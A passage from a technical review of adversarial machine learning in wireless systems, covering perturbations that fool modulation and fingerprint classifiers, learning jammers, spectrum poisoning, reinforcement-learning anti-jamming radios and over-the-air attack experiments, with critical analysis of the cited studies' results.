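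A lower code rate helps more. Hameed and colleagues switched from a code in which two thirds of the transmitted bits are data to one in which half are. With the extra redundancy, QAM64 had no bit errors at SNRs of 16 dB or more, and the eavesdropper's accuracy also fell. The switch cuts the sender's data rate by a quarter.

### Two results for BPSK

Flowers and colleagues measured how much transmit power the perturbation uses. They used the fast gradient sign method on a link without error correction, and again gave the transmitter full knowledge of the classifier. A perturbation 4 dB below the signal reduced the classifier's accuracy on BPSK to about 0% without noticeably affecting the BER, as long as the SNR was above 15 dB.

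At an SNR of 10 dB, the transmitter needs about 2 dB more power, an increase of almost 60%, to keep its original BER with a perturbation 8 dB below the signal. An eavesdropper with a high SNR is then wrong nearly every time, but one with an SNR of 10 dB still recognises BPSK 20% of the time. The stronger perturbation, 4 dB below the signal, fools both eavesdroppers but needs about 4 dB more power, or two and a half times the original. The extra power also makes the transmission easier to detect.

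These results are compatible with the 76% in Hameed and colleagues' table because the perturbations differ in strength. A perturbation 4 dB below the signal has 5.6 times the power of one 11.5 dB below it, and even one 8 dB below has more than twice the power. Both studies found that BPSK is hard to disguise but tolerates strong perturbations. The difference in method can't explain the gap, since Hameed and colleagues used the iterative attack, which is usually stronger. The two studies' figures still shouldn't be plotted on a single curve, because the two networks were trained to recognize different sets of modulations, using different data, and one study defines the SNR per symbol, the other per sample.

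Flowers and colleagues found that evading the classifier degraded the link more with other modulations. QPSK needed about 4 dB more power to bring recognition below 20%. With 8PSK, perturbations strong enough to do the same caused bit errors even without noise, so the link would need error correction. With QAM16, a perturbation 4 dB below the signal caused a bit error rate of 16% without any noise, and often hurt the receiver more than the eavesdropper. They suggest that when the eavesdropper's reception is already poor, the sender should instead lower its power or steer its beam away.

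The eavesdropper also lacks the transmitter's perfect alignment, because it divides its recording into blocks from its own starting point. With a perturbation 12 dB below the signal, a shift of four samples, or half a symbol, raised the classifier's accuracy by 20%. A tuning error of only 0.1% of the sampling rate raised it by about 10%. Flowers and colleagues point out that an eavesdropper could exploit this by classifying the same signal several times with slightly different timing and tuning.

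### How an eavesdropper can train against the perturbation

Hameed and colleagues noticed that eavesdropper networks trained at SNRs of 0 or 10 dB resisted perturbations better than one trained at 20 dB. Noisy training examples are more spread out, so the network learns to tolerate larger deviations from the clean signal before its classification changes.

They then trained a network on signals at 21 SNRs from −20 to 20 dB, presented in random order. Its accuracy reached about 95% without a perturbation. They trained a second network on the same signals using curriculum learning, which starts with the cleanest signals and gradually adds noisier ones. This network was still right more than 60% of the time against an idealised attack, in which the transmitter knows the eavesdropper's noise and adds the perturbation after that noise. Some of the improvement over the original networks came from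 about 20 times as many training examples. The two new networks used the same examples, so the order must account for the difference between them.

The 60% may overstate how robust the network is. Gradient attacks can fail because the gradient is a poor guide, as happened with the neural 5G receivers. Something seems unusual here, because Hameed and colleagues had to weight the BER by 10²⁰ to balance it against this network's loss, compared with at most a million before. They didn't try an attack designed around this, but they found that the transmitter could reduce the eavesdropper's accuracy again, without a large BER, by using a stronger perturbation and the lower code rate.

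### Perturbations that survive a filter

Standard gradient attacks spread the perturbation over the whole band the receiver samples, including the part its filters normally remove. In *Dual-Domain Constraints*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) tested these attacks on an eavesdropper that filters the signal before classifying it, using a dataset of 26 modulations, an SNR of 18 dB and perturbations 20 dB below the signal.

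Four standard attacks changed the network's classification of 92% to 98% of the signals without the filter, but only 41% to 45% with it. The filter reduced the perturbations' power relative to the signal by just 1.3 to 1.6 dB, or between a quarter and a third. Much of the attacks' effect must therefore have come from the part of the perturbations outside the signal's band.

Wen and colleagues' own method applies the filter to the gradient at every step, which keeps the perturbation inside the band. It then restricts the perturbation to the parts of the signal that most influence the classifier. Its success rate fell only from 92.8% to 90.2% after filtering and stayed between about 88% and 90% with other types and widths of filter.

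The eavesdropper's filter could weaken the perturbations in the two earlier studies, by Hameed and by Flowers, far more than those of Wen and colleagues. The earlier studies use eight samples per symbol, so the signal fills only about a sixth of the sampled band, compared with about two thirds at Wen and colleagues' two samples per symbol. If a perturbation in the earlier studies were spread evenly over the whole band, the filter would weaken it by nearly 8 dB.

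Keeping the perturbation inside the band makes it interfere more with the intended receiver. The receiver's filter removes much of an ordinary perturbation, but one designed to pass the eavesdropper's filter will pass the receiver's too. Wen and colleagues don't report a bit error rate, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also added the perturbations to stored signals and assumed the transmitter had full knowledge of the network.

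### Hiding the identity of a device

A sender may care more about hiding its radio fingerprint than its modulation. In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, Yuan and Sahay (2025) study this case from the side of an eavesdropper who wants to know whether a transmission comes from one of a network's trusted devices. The transmitter computes a perturbation against the intended receiver's classifier and relies on the eavesdropper's classifier making similar mistakes. The receiver knows about the perturbation and removes most of it with a neural network trained to do so.

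Yuan and Sahay's eavesdropper classifies spectrograms rather than raw I/Q samples. It makes each spectrogram by cutting the signal into 12 overlapping segments and measuring the strength of 50 frequencies in each. In their tests, the perturbations mainly altered the lowest or highest frequencies, while the eavesdropper's network relied mostly on those in the middle.

The experiment used Wi-Fi recordings from 30 real devices, with the perturbations added digitally. Without a perturbation, the eavesdropper and the receiver were both right about 88% of the time. Under strong perturbations, the accuracy of an eavesdropper that used raw samples fell to between 20% and 30%. An eavesdropper that used spectrograms was still right about 60% of the time if its network had the same design as the receiver's, and about 80% of the time if the design was different.

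These figures are less impressive than they look, because accuracy alone doesn't show how much the eavesdropper learned about the devices. There are only two possible answers, so an eavesdropper that is wrong 80% of the time could reverse its answers and be right 80% of the time, provided it knew about the perturbation. The precision and recall that Yuan and Sahay report also imply that roughly three quarters of the test signals from known devices came from trusted ones. A program that always answered "trusted" would score about 75%, better than the spectrogram method in one case and only slightly worse in the other.

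The advantage also depends on the transmitter not knowing the eavesdropper's design. When the transmitter knew it and computed the perturbation for the spectrogram, the eavesdropper's accuracy fell to low levels again.

Yuan and Sahay altered only the preamble, a known sequence at the start of each transmission. They concluded that the bit error rate would not change because the data samples stayed the same. But a Wi-Fi receiver uses the preamble to estimate the channel, and a wrong estimate distorts all the data that follow. A method for protecting image transmissions relies on this effect.

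### Protecting learned image links

The image decoder that Le and colleagues verified is part of deep joint source-channel coding, in which neural networks in the transmitter and receiver replace separate compression and error correction. As noise increases, the picture gets gradually worse instead of suddenly becoming unreadable, which also helps an eavesdropper with poor reception.

*DeepGuard* (Chi, He and colleagues, 2025) showed this with real radios in an office, which makes it stronger evidence than the simulations. An eavesdropper with a copy of the decoder recovered images even at an SNR of 10 dB. An eavesdropper without a copy did the same by feeding its own pictures into a transmitter of the same type, recording the signals and training a decoder on them. This second approach failed only on the most complex of the three image sets.

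Their defence changes the preamble in a way that only the sender and the intended receiver know. The signal consists of many narrow frequency bands, called subcarriers. On subcarrier k the channel multiplies the transmitted value X_k by H_k, and the receiver uses the preamble to estimate H_k and divide it out. The sender multiplies the preamble on that subcarrier by a secret complex number V_k. An eavesdropper that expects the standard preamble then estimates the channel as H_k V_k and recovers

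H_k X_k / (H_k V_k) = X_k / V_k

so every subcarrier has the wrong strength and phase. The intended receiver knows V_k and gets X_k. Chi and colleagues chose the secret numbers by gradient descent to do as much damage as possible to the eavesdropper's picture.

Over the air, the eavesdropper's images were up to 29 dB worse than the receiver's in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality. A 29 dB gap means about 800 times the squared pixel error. In a test with handwritten digits, the receiver identified 98.4% correctly and the eavesdropper 7.2%, which is no better than guessing. The defence hardly changed the receiver's results, and it worked even when the eavesdropper was closer to the sender than the receiver was.

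The set of numbers V_k is a small secret key. If the set never changes, an eavesdropper that trains on recorded signals can learn to compensate for it. Chi and colleagues therefore give the sender and receiver a list of eight sets and a shared random sequence for choosing among them, but one choice out of eight amounts to only three bits of key. Another possible weakness is that four subcarriers carry known, unaltered pilot values throughout the transmission. An eavesdropper might be able to compare these values with its false channel estimate and work out V_k on those subcarriers. Chi and colleagues did not test any attack that tries to work out V_k directly.

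*Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communications via Multi-Task Learning and Adversarial Perturbations* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no key. It simulates a semantic link, which sends only the information needed for a task, such as identifying the object in a picture. During training, a simulated eavesdropper learns to identify the object from the intercepted signal. The sender and receiver then adjust their networks so that only the receiver can identify it, and the two steps repeat.

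Without this training, an eavesdropper with good reception identified objects about as well as the receiver did. With it, the receiver did better than the eavesdropper, and the training lowered the receiver's image quality by at most 1.55 dB in the reported example. In a second method, a cooperating jammer sends a perturbation computed against a model of the eavesdropper's network. This also gave the receiver an advantage, but the jammer needs to know something about its channel to the eavesdropper, and even finding a silent eavesdropper is difficult.

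With both methods, the gap shrank as the eavesdropper's SNR rose. Training can't remove this limit. The receiver's only secret is its decoder, so an eavesdropper with a copy of the decoder and an equally good channel would do just as well. The protection therefore requires either a secret decoder or, as in Wyner's theory, an eavesdropper with worse reception.

A sender may instead want to conceal that a signal carries hidden data. In *Adaptive Dual-Path Framework for Covert Semantic Communication*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a car that openly transmits a description of the objects in a street scene and hides depth measurements in the same signal. They trained a neural network to distinguish signals with and without hidden data, using labelled examples from the car's own encoder. The network detected data hidden by two simpler methods 100% of the time. Against the new method, which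 trains the encoder to make the two kinds of signal look alike, its accuracy was 56.12%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Making the signals more alike lowered detection to 53.25% but increased the error in the depth measurements by 14%. Even 56% detection may be unsafe for a car that transmits continuously. If the detector's errors were independent, with false alarms and misses equally common, a majority vote over 400 images would be right about 99% of the time. At ten images a second, collecting them takes 40 seconds.

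### Recording, retrying and encryption

An eavesdropper that records a signal can demodulate it with each of the eight possible modulations, even if its classifier picks the wrong one first. If it knows the error-correcting code, it can easily recognise the right modulation, because only that one produces bits that fit the code with few errors. In Hameed and colleagues' scheme, the intended receiver decodes the signal without knowing about the perturbation, so an eavesdropper with equally good reception can do the same. The perturbation hides only which of the eight modulations the sender is using, which is at most three bits of information.

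Often the eavesdropper won't need eight attempts. If a classifier recognises 76% of BPSK blocks, the most common label over a longer recording will probably be correct. When the classifier is nearly always wrong, the eavesdropper can shift the timing and tuning slightly and try again, as Flowers and colleagues suggest.

Misclassification mainly delays the eavesdropper and creates more work for it. This is useful against an opponent that has to act at once, such as a jammer that adapts its interference to the modulation. It could also help against a monitoring system that automatically sorts thousands of signals and keeps only those with certain labels, or protect a message that loses its value within seconds.

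Encryption protects a transmission regardless of the eavesdropper's SNR, its choice of classifier or how well that classifier is trained. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try however long the eavesdropper keeps the recording. Hameed and colleagues present their method as an addition to encryption, for cases where encryption leaks information in other ways or where small devices lack the computing power for it. The second reason is doubtful, because encrypting a block of data takes far less computation than perturbing the signal that carries it. A block of 128 samples holds 16 symbols, which carry at most 64 bits of data with the original code, and the transmitter has to run a neural network forwards and backwards 20 times to perturb it. A universal perturbation would avoid this computation, but Hameed and colleagues didn't test one.

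The case for alternatives to encryption is stronger on radio links that use learned models to send images. Ordinary encryption needs every bit to arrive correctly, but these links send continuous values that always arrive with small errors. Chi and colleagues point out that the encryption methods proposed for such links often need extra computation or reduce the quality of the received image.

Encryption leaves the modulation and the hardware fingerprint exposed, but a perturbation can conceal either one, so a sender can use encryption and perturbation together. Judging what the perturbation adds would require knowing how long an eavesdropper with a recording takes to find the right label. Hameed and colleagues and Flowers and colleagues measured only how often the classifier labels a single block correctly.

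## Simulated contests between learning jammers and learning radios

A jammer can use a neural network just to choose when and where to send ordinary interference, without computing a perturbation. Researchers compare such jammers with three older kinds. A constant jammer transmits all the time, which uses the most energy and makes it easy to find. A random jammer picks time slots by chance. A reactive jammer listens first and transmits only when it detects a signal. A learning jammer tries to predict which transmissions would succeed, to avoid wasting energy on the others.

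### A jammer that listens for acknowledgements

Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi (2018), in *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks*, simulated a radio that shares one channel with another user. The other user's packets arrive at random and wait in a queue. Once that user starts sending, it continues until the queue is empty, so busy and idle periods follow a pattern that a neural network can learn. In each time slot, the radio measures the power on the channel and sends a packet if its neural network classifies the channel as idle. The receiver confirms a successful packet with a short acknowledgement.

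The jammer has no access to the radio's measurements or neural network, so it trains its own. The input is the power the jammer measured in the last ten slots, and the label is whether there was an acknowledgement, which the jammer only has to detect, not decode. In the test, the jammer's network missed 4% of the transmissions that would have succeeded and gave a false alarm in 15% of the other slots.

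Without a jammer, the radio delivered 0.766 packets per slot. The table shows its throughput under three kinds of jamming, first without and then with a defence in which the radio deliberately makes some wrong decisions.

| Jammer | No defence | 10% wrong decisions | 20% wrong decisions | 50% wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in half of the slots | 0.383 | 0.345 | 0.306 | 0.192 |
| Reactive, with a fixed threshold | 0.140 | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.084 |
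| Learned | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.216 | 0.170 |

The learned jammer outperformed the random one partly because it transmitted more often. Judging by its error rates, it jammed about 384 of the 500 test slots. A random jammer that used 384 slots would have cut throughput to about 0.18, not 0.383. The channel was idle 80% of the time, so most slots were worth jamming, and even a constant jammer would have wasted only 23% of its energy. The learned jammer was also as powerful as the radio and just as close to the receiver. When Erpek and colleagues moved it 2.4 times as far away, throughput recovered to 0.558, although its predictions were as accurate as before.

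The study assumes that the jammer detects every acknowledgement, because acknowledgements are short, follow the data after a gap and use robust coding. This is plausible for a single link on a single channel, but less so where receivers group their acknowledgements or send them later on another frequency, since the jammer then has to match each one to the right slot. A jammer also loses training labels when it succeeds, because a jammed packet produces no acknowledgement. In this study, the jammer stops learning when it starts to attack.

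### Wrong decisions as a defence

The radio can spoil the jammer's training data by occasionally sending on a busy channel or staying silent on an idle one. It does this in the slots where its own network is most confident, because those decisions are the easiest to predict. When the radio deliberately made 20% of its decisions wrong, the jammer missed 33% of successful transmissions instead of 4%, and throughput rose from 0.050 to 0.216. Above 20%, the radio lost more from its own wrong decisions than it gained from the jammer's mistakes.

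Even with the defence, throughput is only 28% of its level without a jammer. The defence also backfires against random and reactive jammers, which have no training data to spoil. Erpek and colleagues therefore have the radio try different shares of wrong decisions and keep the one with the highest throughput. This search takes about ten rounds of 500 slots.

That search finds the best response to a jammer that never changes its method. But if the jammer detected that its predictions were failing and went back to simple reactive jamming, a radio that makes the wrong decision 20% of the time would deliver only 0.120 packets per slot.

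### Spectrum poisoning

If a radio checks the channel before sending, an attacker can also keep it silent by transmitting briefly during the check, so that an idle channel appears busy. *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (2019) introduced this attack. Unlike ordinary jamming, which has to reach the receiver, this interference has to reach the transmitter.

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) tested the attack on a much busier channel, with only 96 idle slots out of 500. The paper assumed that sensing takes up 10% of a slot and data 90%. The attacker again trained a network on acknowledgements and interfered only when it expected a successful transmission. Without an attack, the radio successfully used 98.96% of the idle slots. Under attack, it used 3.13%, because it hardly ever tried to send.

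For comparison, an ordinary jammer with enough energy to jam the data in one slot out of nine left the radio with 41.67%. This comparison favored the ordinary jammer, because that much energy would have covered the sensing period of every slot, while the poisoning attacker's network predicted a success in only about a fifth of them. With the energy that poisoning needed, an ordinary jammer could have hit about 11 data periods and left the radio with roughly 88%.

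The attacker can also limit its interference to the period when the radio collects data to retrain its network. The radio has the correct labels for this data, but the attack raises the measured power in many idle slots, so the network learns that a high reading can mean an idle channel. After retraining, when the attacker had stopped transmitting, the radio sent 158 packets instead of 98, and the share that succeeded fell from 97% to 61%. Throughput fell only to 87.27%, so the main effect was extra interference for the other user.

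Deliberately wrong decisions helped here as well. The best throughput, 76.04%, required them in 60% of the slots. But only 18% of the radio's transmissions succeeded, which implies that it sent about 404 packets, more than 300 of them while the other user was transmitting. By this measure of throughput, a radio that ignored its measurements and sent in every slot would do even better against poisoning. Neither radio would be acceptable in a band where another user has priority. Sagduyu and colleagues suggest avoiding this interference by having the receiver withhold some acknowledgements and send some false ones, with a one-bit flag in the transmission to indicate when.

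The attack also depends on speed, because the attacker bases its prediction on a measurement from the current slot. It has to measure, run its network and start transmitting before the radio finishes sensing. On a small embedded computer, the radio's network took 0.31 milliseconds to classify one sample, and the attacker's took about as long. If sensing takes up a tenth of the slot, the slot has to last well over 3 milliseconds for the attacker to finish in time, but a 5G slot lasts at most 1 millisecond.

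### Radios that learn by trial and error

The radios above learn from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each and gradually favours those that pay off. A common method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in situation s. After each step it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

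Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is any action available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. When there are many possible situations, a neural network replaces the table of Q values, and the method is called a deep Q-network.

Learning to plan ahead helps a radio only if its actions affect what the jammer does next. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most earlier studies used jammers that do not respond to the radio, and warn that policies trained this way fail against a jammer that adapts. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (2026) still uses a jammer whose next move is drawn from fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state.

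In one simulation, the jammer measures the power on the channel and jams if the reading is above a threshold. It raises the threshold after jamming, to save energy, and lowers it after staying silent. The radio chooses among 101 power levels and knows only whether its last transmission was jammed. It learned to transmit at just low enough power to keep the reading below the threshold. On average, it achieved 1.83 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth, compared with 0.02 for a radio that always used full power. The best constant power, calculated from the jammer's rule, gives about 1.9, so the radio came close without knowing the rule. When the jammer moved, the radio adapted within a few episodes of 200 slots each.

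The strategy works because the jammer overlooks strong signals. Even in the test with the noisiest jammer receiver, the jammer's lower threshold was about 200 times the noise. A jammer with a threshold closer to its noise would detect far weaker signals, and the radio would have to give up most of its data rate to avoid detection.

With two channels to choose from, the learning radio scored about twice as high as one that switched channels periodically. The score is harder to interpret in this test because it multiplies the number of bits sent by the share received correctly. A link that gets half its bits wrong conveys nothing but still scores half the maximum.

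Other studies try to exploit a reactive jammer's tendency to respond to any signal. In *DeepFake* (2020), the radio sends a fake transmission to provoke the jammer, then harvests energy from the jamming signal or reflects that signal to carry its own data, so a stronger jammer can help the link. *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks* (2021) criticises earlier decoy schemes for assuming full knowledge of the surroundings, and has the radio learn which channel to use as a decoy. *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the approach to several transmitters, which learn together to choose channels and powers that avoid both a reactive jammer and each other.

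### When the jammer keeps learning

In *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025) measured how much a radio's success depends on the jammer's behavior staying the same. Their simulated radio hops among ten channels, and its neural network chooses each one using a record of the power across the whole band over the last 200 milliseconds. The network also predicts the power on each channel during the next hop, which helps it learn faster.

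Against jammers with a fixed pattern, pseudo-random hopping succeeded about 65% of the time, an ordinary deep Q-network 97%, and the new method almost always. The new method was then tested against a jammer that also used reinforcement learning and blocked three neighbouring channels at a time. The radio's throughput was about 95% when this jammer's policy was frozen, but only 70% when the jammer updated its policy as often as the radio did.

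By the logic of the channel-choice game, uniformly random hopping guarantees the same 70% against a jammer that blocks three of ten channels. Zhang and colleagues' main test also included a jammer that sweeps across the band, which would lower the result for random hopping, so their 70% may still be an improvement. But the learned policy has no such guarantee. The simulation also gives the radio a control link that the jammer never blocks. The receiver uses this link to signal the next channel to the transmitter, and the jammer picks up only the acknowledgements.

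A learning radio can also be easier to attack because it learns. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a radio with 16 channels, of which two are usable in any slot. The usable pair changes in a regular order, and the trained radio found a usable channel about 95% of the time, or a little over 85% when it kept trying random channels in a tenth of the slots. The jammer blocks one channel per slot and works in a cycle:

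1. It listens until it can predict the radio's choices.
2. It attacks, and the radio's success rate collapses.
3. When the radio begins to find a way around the jamming, the jammer goes silent, so that the radio returns to its old habits.
4. The jammer retrains briefly and attacks again.

This held the radio that kept exploring to an average success rate of 14%. Even when the jammer was limited to attacking 30% of the slots, the radio succeeded only 34.6% of the time.

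Wang and colleagues tested three defences. The first chose at random among several promising channels, with probabilities that depended on recent success, and raised the rate to 39%. The second switched between two policies trained to share as few moves as possible, and raised it to about 50%. In the third, the radio trained its own imitation of the jammer and changed channel, partly at random, whenever the imitation predicted jamming. This raised the rate to 90%, but it assumes that the real jammer learns in a similar way.

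The 90% result depends on the jammer using a poor strategy. A jammer that knew the two usable channels and attacked one at random would limit any radio to about 50%. The simulated jammer could have learned the order of the channels, since the radio did, but its learning method looked for the single best channel to attack, and the defence exploited that.

Training time is another obstacle. The radio trained for 500,000 slots and the jammer for another 200,000, all with the same channel pattern. At one millisecond per slot, the surroundings must otherwise stay unchanged for almost 12 minutes. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2021), a later study from the same group, extended the attack to several radios that choose both channel and power. As a defence, the radios save copies of their policies during retraining and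 reload those that resemble each other least.

In *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026), a learning jammer faces a jamming detector that also keeps adapting. The jammer chooses among four power levels and two waveforms, and it loses reward when the detector responds. The adaptive detector caught between 86% and 92% of the jamming, compared with 68% to 76% for an older one. Against the older detector, the jammer still gained more from disrupting the link than it lost through detection. With only eight combinations of power and waveform, the jammer had few ways to disguise its signal, so the results may not hold for a jammer that can design its own waveform.

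### Attacks on the reward

An attacker who can reach the training process can corrupt the reward directly. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes such an attack on a learning controller in a spectrum-sharing network. Whenever the controller is doing well, the attacker reverses the sign of its reward or reduces its size, so the controller learns to avoid its best actions. The attacker needs to know the learning algorithm and how the environment responds to each action.

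Reversing a reward also requires a way to change the number that the controller receives. An attacker with only a transmitter can't reverse a reward, but can lower it by jamming transmissions that would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues' jammer lowers the reward this way, without access to the radio's software.

Mobile networks are more valuable targets than a single radio. Some use reinforcement learning for slicing, dividing a network's capacity among services with different guarantees. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) cites work by Tashman and Cherkaoui in which a jammer with a limited budget attacked a learned slicing controller. The network then failed to meet its service guarantees, by an amount that varied between slices. The survey also cites an evasion attack on a program that manages which base station each device connects to.

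### A learned receiver for jammed signals

If a radio can't avoid jamming, its receiver may still recover the data. *Brownian Bridge Diffusion-Assisted Joint Channel Estimation and Data Detection* (She, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step learned receiver for OFDM, the format used by Wi-Fi and 5G, which spreads data over many narrow subcarriers. Jamming that overlaps the pilots in an OFDM link corrupts the channel estimate as well as the data.

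1. It splits the signal into small cells of time and frequency, and a neural network marks the cells that contain jamming.
2. It sets those cells to zero. This removes most of the jamming but also the part of the signal they contained.
3. It estimates the channel from what is left of the pilots, and a second network refines the estimate.
4. A diffusion model reconstructs the transmitted symbols in small steps, and a last network turns them into bit probabilities for the error-correcting decoder.

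An ordinary diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually until a plausible signal remains. The "Brownian bridge" version starts from the damaged signal and ends at the clean one, so it keeps the information that survived. Each step is guided by the channel estimate and the map of deleted cells, which shows where the signal has gaps.

In simulations with several typical kinds of jamming, She and colleagues found that their receiver suppressed interference and recovered bits better than the existing designs they compared it with. They describe two kinds in detail, noise concentrated in a few narrow bands and a tone that sweeps steadily across the band. Both leave many cells clean. Deleting cells wouldn't help against noise spread evenly over the whole signal, because no cells would be clean. A weak perturbation aimed at the pilots, like the one Saini and colleagues used against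 neural 5G receivers, might not stand out enough for the first network to mark it. The simulated jammers follow fixed patterns, so the results don't cover a jammer that learns which cells the receiver fails to mark.

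## Attacks tested with real radios

Only a few groups have transmitted perturbations with real equipment, and each believed its test was the first of its kind. They used software-defined radios, which can send almost any waveform because they do most of their signal processing in software. Sandler, Relich and colleagues disguised the modulation of a signal (*Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). Restuccia, D’Oro and colleagues imitated individual devices (*Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, 2022). Liu, Xu and colleagues attacked a base station from a separate transmitter (*Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, 2023).

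*Magmaw* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) attacked learned links that carry pictures, video, speech and text. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of real devices but added the perturbations on a computer. Most of these papers mix radio tests with work on recordings, so a headline figure may come from either.

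| Study | What the researchers sent by radio | What they did on recordings or in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sandler and colleagues | Signals with a perturbation added by the sender | Tests with extra noise, attacks that aim for a chosen label |
| Restuccia and colleagues | Imitations of five Wi-Fi transmitters | All jamming attacks, all attacks on modulation classifiers |
| Liu and colleagues | A jamming attack on a network that predicts channels | An attack on a localisation system, all black-box attacks |
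| Chang and colleagues | A jamming attack on four kinds of learned link | Training of the attack |
| Ma and colleagues | Ordinary device signals, without perturbations | All attacks |

### A disguised signal at short range

An attack is easiest to test when the sender perturbs its own signal, because the signal and the perturbation arrive together. Sandler and colleagues attacked a modulation classifier whose parameters they knew. They sent signals at 5 GHz to a receiver between 1.2 and 4.9 metres away, and one test had no direct path. At 1.2 metres, the classifier's accuracy was 5.4% lower than in simulation for clean signals and 3.7% lower for perturbed ones, so the perturbation kept most of its effect.

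This worked only because the researchers had computed the universal perturbation with random phase rotations, which they describe as crucial over a real channel. The set-up also helped, because a cable joined the clocks of the two radios and kept their frequencies from drifting apart. To measure the BER, they found the timing and phase by comparing the received signal with a copy of the transmitted signal, which an ordinary receiver does not have.

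Distance could be a bigger obstacle than these tests suggest. In simulation, universal patterns had no effect when enough noise was added after the perturbation. Patterns computed for individual signals still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation, but Sandler and colleagues considered them too slow to compute for a live link.

### RAFA's attack on channel prediction

Liu and colleagues studied a jammer that has no contact with either end of the link, which is a harder position to attack from. Their attack, RAFA (Radio Frequency Attack), uses one antenna and mainly targeted FIRE, a neural network for base stations with several antennas. Such a base station can aim its signal at a phone if it knows the channel to it. In networks that use different frequencies for the two directions, the phone normally has to measure this channel and report it, which takes up spectrum. FIRE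 instead predicts the channel to the phone from the channel in the opposite direction, which the base station can measure itself.

The base station makes that measurement from the preamble, which is publicly known. RAFA sends its perturbation at the same time and so distorts the measurement before FIRE receives it. If v_i is the perturbation on subcarrier i, the base station picks up

v_i · h_i · e^(jφ) · e^(−j2πf_iΔt) + g_i

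Here h_i is the channel from the attacker, f_i is the subcarrier's frequency and g_i is noise. The angle φ is an unknown rotation caused by the mismatch between the attacker's oscillator and the client's. The delay Δt is also unknown, because the attacker cannot tell when the client will start to transmit. RAFA deals with these two unknowns in different ways.

- The attacker does not know the client's channel, so RAFA uses a universal perturbation computed over many recorded channels.
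- It sends copies of the perturbation continuously. A timing error then only rotates each subcarrier, by an angle that depends on its frequency.
- At each step of the computation, it tries ten random combinations of rotation, delay and noise, and changes the perturbation to increase FIRE's average error over all of them.
- To learn its own channel h_i, the attacker listens to the base station's regular broadcasts. It corrects for the base station's higher transmit power with figures from public filings.

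The base station also processes its measurement before passing it to FIRE, and some of the processing steps have no usable gradient. Liu and colleagues replaced those steps with smooth approximations so that they could compute a gradient through the whole chain.

The tests of RAFA took place in a 10 by 7 metre laboratory with metal cupboards and other reflecting objects. A Wi-Fi router with four antennas served as the base station, and a software radio acted as the client at 16 positions, some without a direct path to the attacker. The attacker and the router did not move. In each of five rounds per position, the attacker transmitted RAFA's perturbation, an ordinary universal perturbation and Gaussian noise for 10 seconds each.

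Without an attack, FIRE's predictions had an SNR of 17.8 dB, counting prediction error as noise. RAFA lowered the SNR by 4.1 dB on average, which made the error power about 2.5 times as large. In the worst tenth of cases, the SNR fell by more than 7 dB. Gaussian noise and the ordinary universal perturbation each lowered it by about 2 dB, making the error power about 1.6 times as large. RAFA's average power at the base station was 4.7% of the client's, a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 13 dB.

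Liu and colleagues calculated from the SNR that the resulting loss of data rate was 27%, compared with 13% for noise. They did not measure traffic.

The comparison with noise may overstate RAFA's advantage. Liu and colleagues gave all three signals the same limit on peak amplitude, not the same average power. Gaussian noise rarely comes near its peak, so at the same peak it usually carries less power than a computed pattern. The comparison with the ordinary universal perturbation is probably fairer, because a similar computation produced both perturbations. The ordinary one, designed without regard to the channel and timing, was no better than noise after it crossed the room.

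### What the attacker had to know

Liu and colleagues also used data from the radio test to evaluate RAFA with parts of its design removed. When the design ignored the attacker's channel, the loss in SNR was 59.5% smaller. That would leave a loss of about 1.6 dB, no more than noise caused. When the design made no allowance for timing and phase, the loss was only 7.5% smaller, probably because FIRE's own processing corrects such offsets.

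The attack is slow to adapt because it needs to know the channel exactly. Computing a perturbation took 13 seconds on average, and about 30 seconds with the settings of the main test. At 5 GHz, the rotation the attacker measured becomes wrong if the attacker's antenna moves by a few centimetres. People walking between the attacker and the base station could have a similar effect. The client can move more freely because the perturbation does not depend on the client's position.

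In the radio test, the attacker also had FIRE's parameters. Liu and colleagues tested a black-box attack only on recordings, using a substitute network with four fewer layers, trained on different data from the same room. At slightly higher power, this attack caused a loss of 5.7 dB, only 0.5 dB less than the white-box attack. However, an attacker outside the building would have to collect training data elsewhere.

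The second target was DLoc, a neural network that locates a device from the channels measured by four Wi-Fi access points with four antennas each. Liu and colleagues did not have the robot that DLoc's creators used to record true positions, so they attacked the creators' published recordings and took the attacker's channels from the same data. RAFA increased the median error from 1.04 metres to 1.75 metres. The ordinary universal perturbation added 2 cm. The paper gives the increase from Gaussian noise as 2 cm in one place and 8 cm in another.

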